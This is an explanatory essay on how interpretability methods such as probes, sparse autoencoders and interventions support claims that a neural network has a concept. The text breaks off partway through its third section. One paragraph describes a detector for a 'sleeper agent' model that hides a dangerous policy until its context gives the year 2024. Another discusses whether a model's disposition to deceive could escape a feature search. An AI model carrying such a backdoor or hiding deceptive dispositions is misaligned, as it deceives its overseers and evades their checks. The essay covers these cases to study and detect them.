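# What it means for an interpretability method to identify a model's concept

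## What interpretability methods return and what a concept claim says

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its constants, called weights, are learned from examples rather than chosen by a programmer, so nobody knows in advance what an intermediate number in the chain stands for. Researchers have built various methods for finding out, and they often report claims about concepts, such as that one network contains a feature for Arabic script, another encodes the state of a game board, and another has a direction for refusing harmful requests. A concept here is a property or condition that a network supposedly detects or represents, such as redness.

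Similar claims that a method has identified a model's concept can rest on very different evidence. A researcher may have shown only that some activity inside the network correlates with the concept, or may have changed that activity and found that the output changed too. The difference is easiest to see in a network small enough to work through by hand.

### Layers, activations and directions

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and passes the new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation. Each position in the list is a neuron, and one can picture the activation as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

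Suppose a network receives pictures of objects that are either red or blue and either egg-shaped or cube-shaped, and outputs one of four made-up words. A middle layer has only two neurons, h = (colour, shape). The first is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is +1 for a cube and −1 for an egg.

| Object | Activation h | Output word |
|---|---|---|
| red cube | (+1, +1) | "rube" |
| red egg | (+1, −1) | "regg" |
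| blue cube | (−1, +1) | "blube" |
| blue egg | (−1, −1) | "blegg" |

The last layer uses the activation to compute a score for each word, then outputs the word with the highest score. The scores are: colour + shape for "rube", colour − shape for "regg", −colour + shape for "blube", and −colour − shape for "blegg". For a red cube, the scores are 2, 0, 0 and −2, so the output is "rube".

Language models have the same components in far larger numbers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer produces a vector for each token, often with thousands of numbers. Ideally, each neuron would have a function we could name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, describes such a neuron for the concept blue. Its activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and turning it up or down shifts the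 model's output towards or away from blue-related things. But many real neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which is why much of the field has moved from studying neurons to studying directions.

A direction is a fixed vector φ in activation space, and the dot product φᵀh measures how far an activation h lies along it. Suppose we rotate the toy layer by 45 degrees. Its two neurons now hold (colour + shape)/√2 and (colour − shape)/√2, so a red cube gives (1.41, 0), a red egg (0, 1.41), a blue cube (0, −1.41) and a blue egg (−1.41, 0). Neither neuron separates red from blue on its own, since the first is zero for both red eggs and blue cubes, and the second is zero for both red cubes and blue eggs. But the direction (1, 1) still separates them, with a dot product of 1.41 for both red objects and −1.41 for both blue ones. If we rotate the last layer's weights to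 match, the network outputs the same words as before.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks generally encode concepts this way. Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings and list a fair number of counterexamples.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

To build a probe, a researcher collects a layer's activations for many inputs, labels each input as red or not red, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activation. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w and b are learned in training, and g turns the score into a prediction. The researcher gets back an accuracy figure and a direction, w.

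In the toy network, w = (1, 0) with b = 0 classifies every colour correctly. So does w = (1, 0.5), which gives the four objects, in the order of the table, scores of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't determine a single direction, even here. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the same point about a probe that predicts the sentiment of a text with 95% accuracy. Many directions may do about as well, and the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with sentiment.

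Some of a probe's accuracy can also come from the probe itself. A linear probe on BERT, an early language model, predicts parts of speech with over 97% accuracy. According to Joshi and colleagues, Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that probes of similar capacity also score well on random labels. The usual remedy is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's.

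A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It takes in a great many activations from one place in the network. Its encoder turns each activation h into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild h as a sum of dictionary directions weighted by the entries of z. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the columns of D are the dictionary directions. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second, with its strength set by λ, penalises activity in z. What comes out is the dictionary and, for each input, a short list of which items (latents) are active and how strongly. For the toy layer four latents pointing along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) would do: a red cube is the first plus the third. Red and blue need a latent each because the entries of z can't go negative. One latent per kind of object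 would rebuild the four activations just as well.

This output has no labels. A researcher, or now often another language model, has to look at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and write a description. Predicting when the latent is active on new text is a real test of that description, but as Joshi and colleagues point out, passing it doesn't confirm that the latent has any causal role.

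That requires an intervention, which replaces a value at a chosen place inside a running network and returns the resulting change in the output. If we give the toy network a red cube and overwrite the colour neuron with −1, the activation becomes (−1, +1) and the output becomes "blube". If we overwrite the neuron with 0 instead, "rube" and "blube" tie at a score of 1 while both egg words score −1, so the network has lost the colour but kept the shape.

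An interchange intervention takes the replacement value from a second input. For example, we can run the network on a blue egg, copy the colour entry, and paste it into the run on the red cube. The output is again "blube", the word for an object with the egg's colour and the cube's shape, which neither picture shows. Crude damage to the layer would be unlikely to produce exactly that word. But an intervention requires a guess about which part of the network to change, and that guess usually comes from a probe or an SAE.

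### Two senses of "feature"

What these methods find is usually called a "feature", a word with two meanings that people often confuse. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (Williams, 2024) separates them using the distinction in philosophy of mind between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that does the representing, and the content is the object, property or relation outside the system that it represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the toy network, the vehicle is the first neuron (after the rotation, the direction (1, 1)), and we would like to say that the content is red.

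Williams's examples come from two founding papers of the field. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "Features are connected by weights", which can only be true of vehicles. The same paper describes a neuron that responds to cats' eyes, furry legs and the fronts of cars, "not some subtle shared feature", and here "feature" must mean something in the picture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) mostly uses the word for a property of the input, such as the colour red, but it also gives curve detectors as an example, and these are in the network rather than the image.

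The slide happened despite attempts to define the term. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three definitions: any function of the input, the presence of a human-understandable concept in the input, and a property of the input to which a large enough network will reliably dedicate a neuron. It uses the third as a working definition, acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular, and advises against committing to any definition too early.

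Two reviews published within months of each other in 2024 define "feature" differently. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the activations encode, which makes it a content. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations that cannot be disentangled further, which makes them vehicles. The difference matters because answering a question about content, such as whether a vision model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things, can leave open the question about vehicles, such as whether it does so with a single neuron or a direction, and in which layer. The reverse is also true. It is clearer to use "feature" for the internal item that a method returns, which is a candidate vehicle, and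 "concept" for the property it supposedly represents.

Barez and colleagues define a feature associated with a concept c as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to, the presence or expression of c". A probe or a well-labelled latent can meet the predictive requirement, but only an intervention can test causal relevance, so most entries in an SAE's dictionary are not yet known to be features in this sense. The definition doesn't require the structure to be the only one associated with c. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction steering a model towards or away from refusing requests may be one of several representations of refusal.

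The definition also assumes that someone knows which concept c is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) asks what makes something represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. What it represents might depend on its relation to inputs, behaviour, the training examples or other vehicles. The paper points to criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for testing claims about what something represents.

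Neuroscientists have long faced this problem. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cells in the visual cortex that textbooks call edge detectors. Such a cell responds to a bright patch next to a dark one. Correlation alone is compatible with saying that the cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, or a bit of texture.

### Four claims in one sentence

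When someone reports that the toy network has the concept red, they could mean any of these:

- One can read from the activations whether the object is red.
- Some component of the network responds to red.
- The network uses the information that the object is red.
- The network has the same concept of red that people have.

Readability is the least demanding. In the loosest usage that Baker and colleagues describe, any internal state that depends statistically on something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Whether information counts as readable also depends on its format and on how powerful a reader one allows. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing.

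For some purposes, readability is enough. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally when its context gives the year as 2023 but follows a hidden dangerous policy when the year is 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues averaged the model's activations on prompts where the assistant answers yes to whether it is doing something dangerous, and separately on prompts where it answers no. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction and projected new activations onto it. The resulting score picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC of over 99%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking. They explained that the two groups of activations lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. The score is therefore useful as an alarm but is weak evidence about how the model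 works.

The claim that a component responds to red is stronger than the claim that red can be read from the layer. In the rotated layer, red is perfectly readable, but neither neuron responds to red in general. One is positive only for red cubes and the other only for red eggs. A probe can get its answer by combining thousands of neurons, none of which is specifically related to the concept.

A method can also find a property that the model doesn't use. If the toy layer had a third neuron that recorded whether the object is furry, and the last layer multiplied it by zero, a probe would read furriness without error and a component would respond to it. But changing that neuron would never alter a word of the output. Something like this seems to happen in real models. Elazar and colleagues found in 2021, in work that Joshi and colleagues cite, that how accurately a probe extracts a property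 does not correlate with how much the property matters for the model's task.

Joshi and colleagues therefore limit the claims that each kind of evidence can support. If a probe can predict from a layer whether a model will refuse a request, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, they can say that it does so under the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal. Joshi and colleagues think much of the literature makes stronger claims than its evidence supports. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude too little. Barez and colleagues note that if a model performs just as well after a piece of information is removed, it may have had a second copy.

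None of this compares the model's concepts with people's. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that a machine's concept of sentiment differs from a human one, and that careful inspection would reveal differences even between human and machine concepts that seem to match. For concepts in general, this is an expectation, not a finding, but the toy network shows how easily such differences could arise. Every object it has been given was red or blue, so "red" and "not blue" describe its colour neuron equally well. People can easily say that a green cube is neither red nor blue. The table's four rows don't determine the colour neuron's value for a green cube, and the last layer can only output "rube", "regg", "blube" or "blegg".

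In this network, a probe reads red from the layer without error, the first neuron responds to red, and swapping that neuron's value swaps the word. Someone who cares only about those four kinds of object may have no further questions, but someone about to show the network a green cube will. What would make "this network has the concept red" true?

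## The view that concepts are objects inside the network

On the most literal view, a network has the concept red if something inside it stands for red. This could be a neuron, a direction or something more complicated. Training put it there, and it would be there even if nobody looked, so the claim that a method has found it can be right or wrong. Much of the work on SAEs assumes something like this, although many of the researchers would probably defend only a weaker version.

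### Activations as sums of directions

On the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions:

h ≈ Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction for one concept, and aᵢ measures how strongly that concept is present in the current input. In the toy network, (1, 0) is the direction for colour and (0, 1) the direction for shape, so the activation for a red egg is 1·(1, 0) − 1·(0, 1). *Toy Models of Superposition* splits the hypothesis into two claims, that activations decompose into features one can understand independently of each other and that each of these features is a direction. Computing the aᵢ from the input can take many nonlinear steps, as it does when deciding whether a photograph contains a dog. Only the last step, from the aᵢ to h, has to be a sum.

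The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if there were one direction for gender and another for royalty.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect networks to represent concepts as directions. Most of a network's arithmetic is multiplication and addition. A neuron starts by taking the dot product of its weights with the previous layer's activation, so it can detect a concept that lies along a direction in a single step. Extracting a concept stored in a more complicated way would take several layers. Once a network has learned to use a direction in one context, the same weights also work in others.

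### Superposition

A layer with n neurons has room for only n perpendicular directions, which seems too few for each concept to have its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that large language models contain information about little-known people, and presumably about more of them than the models have neurons. The proposed solution is superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular.

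"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrates this with a tiny network that compresses a list of five made-up features, x, into two numbers, h = Wx, and is trained to reconstruct the list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the features are nearly always active, the network represents the two most important ones as perpendicular directions and drops the other three. If each feature is absent from 80% of inputs, the network stores four of them, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

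We can calculate how much the features in the pentagon interfere with one another. Suppose the five directions have length 1 and are evenly spaced, so that neighbours have a dot product of 0.31 and non-neighbours −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the other two. Adding a bias of −0.31 and then applying the ReLU sets the four false readings to zero, but it also reduces the reading for feature 1 to 0.69. Slightly longer vectors would restore that reading to 1.

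But if features 1 and 3 are both active, their sum points exactly along the direction for feature 2, with a length of 0.62. After the bias and the ReLU, only feature 2 has a positive reading, even though it is inactive. If each feature is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, any given pair is active together on only 1% of them. The network can store three more features this way, but it occasionally makes a bad mistake.

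The trade gets much better in larger spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, though some popular figures overstate this. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) repeats an estimate that 100 dimensions can easily hold 100,000 directions at angles of 88 to 92 degrees. That can't be right, because a standard result called the Welch bound implies that at least one pair among so many directions must be almost 6 degrees away from perpendicular. Large spaces can still hold many more nearly perpendicular directions than they have dimensions, but with somewhat more interference than the estimate implies.

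In this tiny network, the view that features are objects is correct. The researchers made up the five features themselves, so they know what the network is storing. *Toy Models of Superposition* therefore calls the sparse structure the model's "ground truth" rather than a useful interpretation after the fact. It also says it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, where nobody has the list x.

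### What counts as a feature

Without that list, one can write the same activation as a sum of directions in infinitely many ways, so the object view needs a principle for picking out the right directions. The three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* are attempts at one, but each has a problem.

Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad. When we rotated the toy layer, its first neuron became (colour + shape)/√2, which is as much a function of the input as colour is. The paper gives the example that cat and car seem to be features, while cat + car seems to be a mixture of features. A definition should explain this difference.

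A definition of "feature" that counts only properties humans can understand leaves out too much. AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described yet. It would be odd for that structure to become a feature only once somebody understood it.

The working definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, avoids both problems. It works well for features like curve detectors, which researchers have found in many vision models above a certain size. But *Toy Models of Superposition* concedes that it is unhelpful for the much more common features that researchers have only seen in superposition or only hypothesised. Nobody can train the imagined larger network to check whether it would dedicate a neuron to such a feature.

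There is also some reason to doubt that each neuron would respond to a single feature even in a network with neurons to spare. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, which gives a lower loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

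A one-neuron network isn't "sufficiently large," so this doesn't refute the definition. But Bricken and colleagues also trained networks whose neurons typically fired one at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still responded to mixtures.

### Curve detectors

The earliest detailed case for a concept as an object didn't need any of this machinery, because the object was a single neuron. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah and colleagues, studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and argued that some of its neurons detect curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a particular orientation. They had seven lines of evidence:

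- Feature visualisation: they optimised an image to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, and the result was full of curves.
- Dataset examples: the natural images that activate the neuron most contain curves at the right orientation.
- Synthetic examples: artificially drawn curves activate it too.
- Joint tuning: as they rotated a curve, one detector stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started.
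- Implementation: the weights leading into the neuron look like a procedure for detecting curves.
- Use: neurons in later layers that ought to need curves, such as circle detectors, take input from it.
- Handwritten circuits: when they set weights by hand to detect curves, the resulting neurons behaved much like the trained ones.

This is strong evidence because the seven lines of evidence could easily have given conflicting results. For example, a neuron that responds to curves only because they often appear on dog ears would probably not respond to curves drawn on their own, and its incoming weights would look different. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), added tests of invariance, in which they varied drawn curves in ways a curve detector should ignore. They regard these tests as their most compelling evidence. They also argued that the neurons are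 pure, in the sense that they have no meaningful second function. The neurons respond weakly to straight edges and angles, but Cammarata and colleagues consider this a natural by-product of how the network detects curves, and think any second function would have to be rare.

Curves were a favourable case, though, because they are simple shapes, they matter early in vision, and one can draw as many as one likes. Also, none of the seven lines of evidence involves removing a curve detector and measuring what the classifier can no longer do.

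### The Arabic-script latent

Neurons in language models are usually less obliging. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They therefore looked for directions, using a sparse autoencoder. For an activation h, the SAE computes

z = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b_d) + bₑ)

ĥ = Dz + b_d

Training minimises the same loss as before, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity in z. The first line is the encoder. Each row of Wₑ is a template, and the ReLU sets a latent to zero unless the activation matches its template well enough to overcome the bias in bₑ. The second line is the decoder. The columns of D must have length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and scaling up D to compensate, without making z sparser.

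More accurate algorithms exist for this kind of problem. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it can handle very large datasets and partly because they worried that a better algorithm might recover structure that the language model itself can't read. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers. The worry makes sense on the object view, where the aim is to find the model's features rather than the best possible compression of its activations.

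"Towards Monosemanticity" studied a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with one layer, and decomposed its 512 neurons using 8 billion activations. The paper's dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and it mostly analysed one with 4,096. One latent in that dictionary, named A/1/3450, seemed to respond to Arabic script. To check this without relying on anyone's impressions, the paper scored each token by how much more likely it would be in Arabic script than in the data as a whole. This is easy to estimate because Arabic characters occupy known blocks of Unicode.

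| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Specificity: when the latent is active, is the text Arabic? | Arabic script makes up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of those that activate the latent, and 98% of those that activate it strongly |
| Sensitivity: when the text is Arabic, is the latent active? | Correlation of 0.74 between the latent and the Arabic score over 40 million tokens |
| Downstream effect: does it change the output as expected? | Setting it to zero made Arabic tokens less likely |
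| Is it just a neuron? | It draws on at least 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages |
| Universality: does it appear in another model? | The best match in a second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a correlation of 0.91 |

The downstream test is particularly valuable because the SAE's training doesn't use the model's output. If the latent had merely captured a pattern in the text, there would be no reason for removing it to damage predictions of Arabic in particular. The only tokens that became more likely without it were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. Bricken and colleagues also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and forced the latent to its maximum instead of removing it, and the continuations fitted their interpretation.

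The sensitivity result fits less well with the view that each concept is a single object. Latent A/1/3450 failed to fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another latent for Arabic script fired on exactly those instances. When the model's tokeniser splits an Arabic character into two tokens, A/1/3450 usually fires only on the second, and a third latent fires on the first. So the concept of Arabic script corresponds to a small group of latents, at least in this dictionary.

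Universality also calls for caution because the two transformers had the same design and learned from the same data, so a shared latent might reflect the data as much as how networks work. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they think the match suggests that features have some existence beyond individual models. The latents' effects on the output matched less closely, and they suspect that most of each latent's small effects are noise from other features sharing the same neurons. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) have since come to see this noise as a central obstacle to describing what a model does in general rather than on one example.

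Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked latents that were easy to test. They also acknowledge that features have a nearly linear effect on the output of a one-layer model, which makes linear features more likely there than in deeper models. Some of what an SAE returns isn't in the model at all. Many of their dictionaries contained a cluster of latents that almost never fired and almost never made sense, which they attributed to the training of the SAE.

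### Circles, curves and pieces of the weights

A single direction doesn't suit some concepts. If a network arranged the days of the week along a line from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be the farthest apart, even though they are adjacent in the week. On a circle, day k can sit at (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), so every day is next to its neighbours and "three days later" is a rotation by three sevenths of a turn from any starting day. Neither coordinate is much use alone. The cosine, for example, is the same for day 1 and day 6.

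Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B contain circles of this kind for days of the week and months. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that both models use them for calendar arithmetic. A circle is hard to treat as just two directions, because its two coordinates aren't independent and nobody would call the cosine of the weekday a concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* had already noted that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

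In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters it has used since the last break. They found that it represents this count as a position along a curve that winds through several dimensions. An SAE divides the curve into a series of latents, each active for one range of counts. These latents are real patterns, but a list of them would leave out their order along the curve, which is what makes counting possible.

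Other researchers now look for the object in the network's weights instead of its activations. Parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits the weights into components. Training favors components that are individually simple and add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. In small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, the method recovered those mechanisms. On this view, the object is a mechanism that computes something, and the activation pattern is its output.

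Each of these extensions is a reasonable response to evidence, but together they make the object view harder to refute. A researcher who can't find a direction for a concept can look for a circle, then a curve, and then search the weights. The claim that there is some object for Arabic script in the network is much safer than the claim that there is a direction for it in a particular layer, but it tells us much less.

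### Does the architecture force concepts to be linear?

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) tries to show that transformers represent concepts as directions because of their architecture. Parts of a transformer pass information to each other through purely linear maps. One is the unembedding matrix, W_U, which turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token. Another is the part of each attention head that copies information from one token to another. The paper argues that any concept that passes through such a map must occupy the same subspace in every context.

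They call a feature f communicable if at least two contexts share a value of it, and if some fixed weighting φ of the output scores recovers it in every context c:

φᵀW_U h(c) = g(f(c))

Let w = W_Uᵀφ, so that the left-hand side is wᵀh(c). If f has the same value in two contexts, then so does wᵀh, and the two activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. So in every context, all the information about f that the linear map uses lies along w.

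The proof is short because the definition already assumes that a fixed linear readout recovers the concept, which is close to the conclusion that the concept is readable along a fixed direction. How many of a model's concepts are communicable in this sense is an empirical question. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument may not cover nonlinear steps, such as the one that determines which tokens an attention head copies from.

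Saurez and colleagues also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 (arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours) and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. In some runs, the model reached about 95% accuracy while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%, and the activations didn't arrange the numbers in a circle. In other runs, the circle appeared and the probe worked as well. They take this as support for their view that the need for linear structure comes from linear readouts. It also means that a network can use information that no linear probe can find, as long as the layer reading it is nonlinear, and transformers contain many nonlinear layers.

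Their evidence from language models is mixed. If concepts have fixed directions, the activation for the word "France" should point the same way as the activation for "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, they found this alignment in 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset. When they used only the class names as directions, the best head sorted descriptions into six kinds of animal with 84% accuracy, but sentences into six emotions with only 52%. In GPT-2 Small, accuracy on the animal task was 25%, compared with 17% for guessing. Reporting only the best head also makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is.

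### Features as evidence of understanding

If such objects exist, they might matter for more than engineering. Beckmann and Queloz argue that features amount to a basic kind of understanding. They draw on a tradition in epistemology that treats understanding something as grasping how its parts or aspects connect. A feature does some of this by linking very different inputs to a single internal state. Their main example is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model than the one with the Arabic latent. It responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages, and reaches its highest values only when the bridge is present.

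Beckmann and Queloz don't think this is enough. Any system that compresses text efficiently will have internal variables that correlate with things in the world, and a correlation doesn't make a variable *about* the bridge. So they also require that the feature play a causal role in the model's behaviour and that the model use it in a way that explains the model's successes. As evidence of the causal role, they cite an experiment in which Templeton and colleagues fixed the latent at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model produced an answer describing itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

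This is good evidence that the latent has a causal effect, but weaker evidence that the model relies on it to get things right, because the model gave a false answer under a setting that never occurs in normal use. Evidence that removing the latent makes the model worse at ordinary questions about the bridge would fit their requirement better. Beckmann and Queloz are also careful about the foundations. They compare superposition to the caloric theory of heat, which was useful for a time but turned out to be false, and they note that researchers still debate whether SAEs find a model's own features.

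### Doubts about single neurons

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, uses a similar pair of requirements to argue against one part of the object view, the claim that networks store human concepts in individual units. On his account, a part of a model represents a concept if the part is active when the concept is present, and if removing or altering the part removes or changes the concept's effect on the model's predictions. He accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts, along with many that people don't use.

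Much of his case concerns network dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. It compares the region of an image where a unit is most active with the region that a person has marked as, say, a wheel. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Freiesleben observes that even the best examples in the paper score at most 30%, and that a unit counts as a detector if it scores at least 4%. Two regions of equal size that share only 8% of their area would pass. Even in the most interpretable network that Bau and colleagues tested, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while as many as 37 units matched "airplane".

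The results on removal are no better for single units. In a later study, removing units reduced accuracy on the class in question by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. That extrapolation could be wrong, because if the 37 units carry the same information, removing one would do little harm even if the network depended heavily on the group. He also cites Leavitt and Morcos, who found that discouraging neurons from specialising in particular classes sometimes improved performance, so a network doesn't seem to need specialised neurons to do well.

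Räz, whom Freiesleben discusses, was less sceptical, and in 2023 found the evidence for concepts in single units compelling, while calling for more methods and for using several together. But most defenders of the object view can agree with Freiesleben about neurons, because superposition would produce poor matches between concepts and single units. Those poor matches are why the field moved to directions.

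However, Freiesleben's two requirements also apply to directions, and the Arabic-script latent meets them only in part. It is active in the right places, and removing it makes predictions of Arabic worse. But in Freiesleben's example, a network can no longer add once a certain part is removed, and removing this latent did not cause such a complete loss. One wouldn't expect it to, because the same dictionary contains several other latents for Arabic script.

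### The strong version of the view

Some people who work with SAEs also have doubts. They consider the weak linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent many things as directions, well supported. But they doubt the strong version, that networks represent everything this way and each direction stands for one simple, understandable concept. If the strong version were true, a complete enough catalogue of features would fully describe the model.

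One problem is that it's unclear what a simple concept is. Dog might be a single concept or a compound of breeds, and a network might have a direction for dogs, for greyhounds, or for both. An SAE doesn't settle the matter, because its training rewards sparse reconstruction and nothing else. In the toy network, latents for red, blue, cube and egg rebuild a red cube as 1 + 1, which costs 2λ in the sparsity penalty. A latent for red cubes, with direction (1, 1)/√2, rebuilds it alone with a value of 1.41, which costs only 1.41λ. The same goes for the other three objects. So the SAE does better with a separate latent for each kind of object, even though the network computes its output from colour and shape. In the extreme, a wide enough SAE could memorise every activation in its training data and explain nothing. (SAEs trained on the same layer can also disagree with each other, which is a separate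 problem.)

A direction can also be real without standing for a concept in the world. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network contained a similar counter, h ≈ Σ aᵢdᵢ could hold exactly, and a researcher who looked at the inputs that activate the counter might see no pattern. To understand the counter, they would have to know the procedure it belongs to.

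A system can behave as if it had a piece of knowledge without containing an object that represents it. A chess program may rank one move above another because it has searched thousands of positions. It has to store that ranking somewhere, but it may have no internal state that stands for the reason the move is better. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. Someone could know how a knight moves because their habits produce legal moves, without having an inner statement of the rule.

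Existing discoveries, such as the curve detectors and the Arabic-script latent, would be just as real if the strong version were false, but this argument undermines any inference from a missing feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* raises the possibility of listing all of a model's features and confirming that none is a "deceptive behavior" feature. However, it expects that models will need to represent bad behaviour anyway, and suggests checking which circuits use the feature instead. If a disposition to deceive can be tacit, even a complete list with no deception feature wouldn't rule it out.

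Even where there clearly is an object, finding it doesn't settle which concept it represents. The direction of A/1/3450 is a list of 512 numbers, and nobody could tell from the list alone that the latent has to do with Arabic. Bricken and colleagues had to work that out from the tokens that activate the latent and the tokens it makes more likely. If one latent responded only to Arabic characters and another also responded to Arabic grammar, a researcher would have to test them on different inputs to tell which was which.

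## The view that a concept is identified by which inputs are treated alike

If inputs reveal which concept a latent represents, they could also define that concept. On this second view, a network's concept is a way of sorting inputs, and a neuron or direction matters only because it sorts them that way.

To make this precise, let φ be any quantity one can compute inside the network, such as the value of one neuron or the whole activation of a layer. Two inputs x and x′ are equivalent when φ(x) = φ(x′). The inputs that share a value form a level set, also known as the preimage of that value, and the level sets divide all the inputs into groups that don't overlap. On this view, the concept is that division, or partition. The toy network's four objects give these:

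| Quantity φ | Groups of inputs with the same value |
|---|---|
| Colour neuron | {red cube, red egg}, {blue cube, blue egg} |
| Shape neuron | {red cube, blue cube}, {red egg, blue egg} |
| First neuron after the 45-degree rotation | {red cube}, {red egg, blue cube}, {blue egg} |
| Whole activation | each object alone |

On this view, the colour neuron's partition is, strictly speaking, the concept of colour, and red is one of its two groups. A neuron with the signs reversed would give the same partition, so one can't tell a red detector from a blue detector unless one also specifies which group the neuron detects.

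Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) argue in *InversionView* that the information in an activation is the set of inputs that produce similar activations. This is almost the same view, but about information rather than concepts. If an activation encodes only that the subject of a sentence is John, then every sentence about John should produce a similar activation, whether he is on leave or has a dog. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) had made a similar point about single units in vision models. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, they argued that the one image that excites a unit most reveals less about its function than the whole set of images that excite it strongly.

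### Changing a layer's coordinates

The best argument for the view, from John Wentworth's *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, is that neurons and directions depend on how activations are encoded, which can change without affecting the network's behaviour. Suppose a layer passes its activation h to the next layer, which computes f(h). The first layer could instead pass T(h), where T is any reversible re-encoding, and the next layer could undo T before applying f. It would then compute f(T⁻¹(T(h))), which equals f(h), so the network would give the same output for every input. If a method assigned different meanings to the two versions, the difference would reflect only the choice of encoding.

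The 45-degree rotation is a mild example. It mixes colour with shape in both neurons, but the direction (1, 1) still separates red from blue, so the partition by colour is unchanged.

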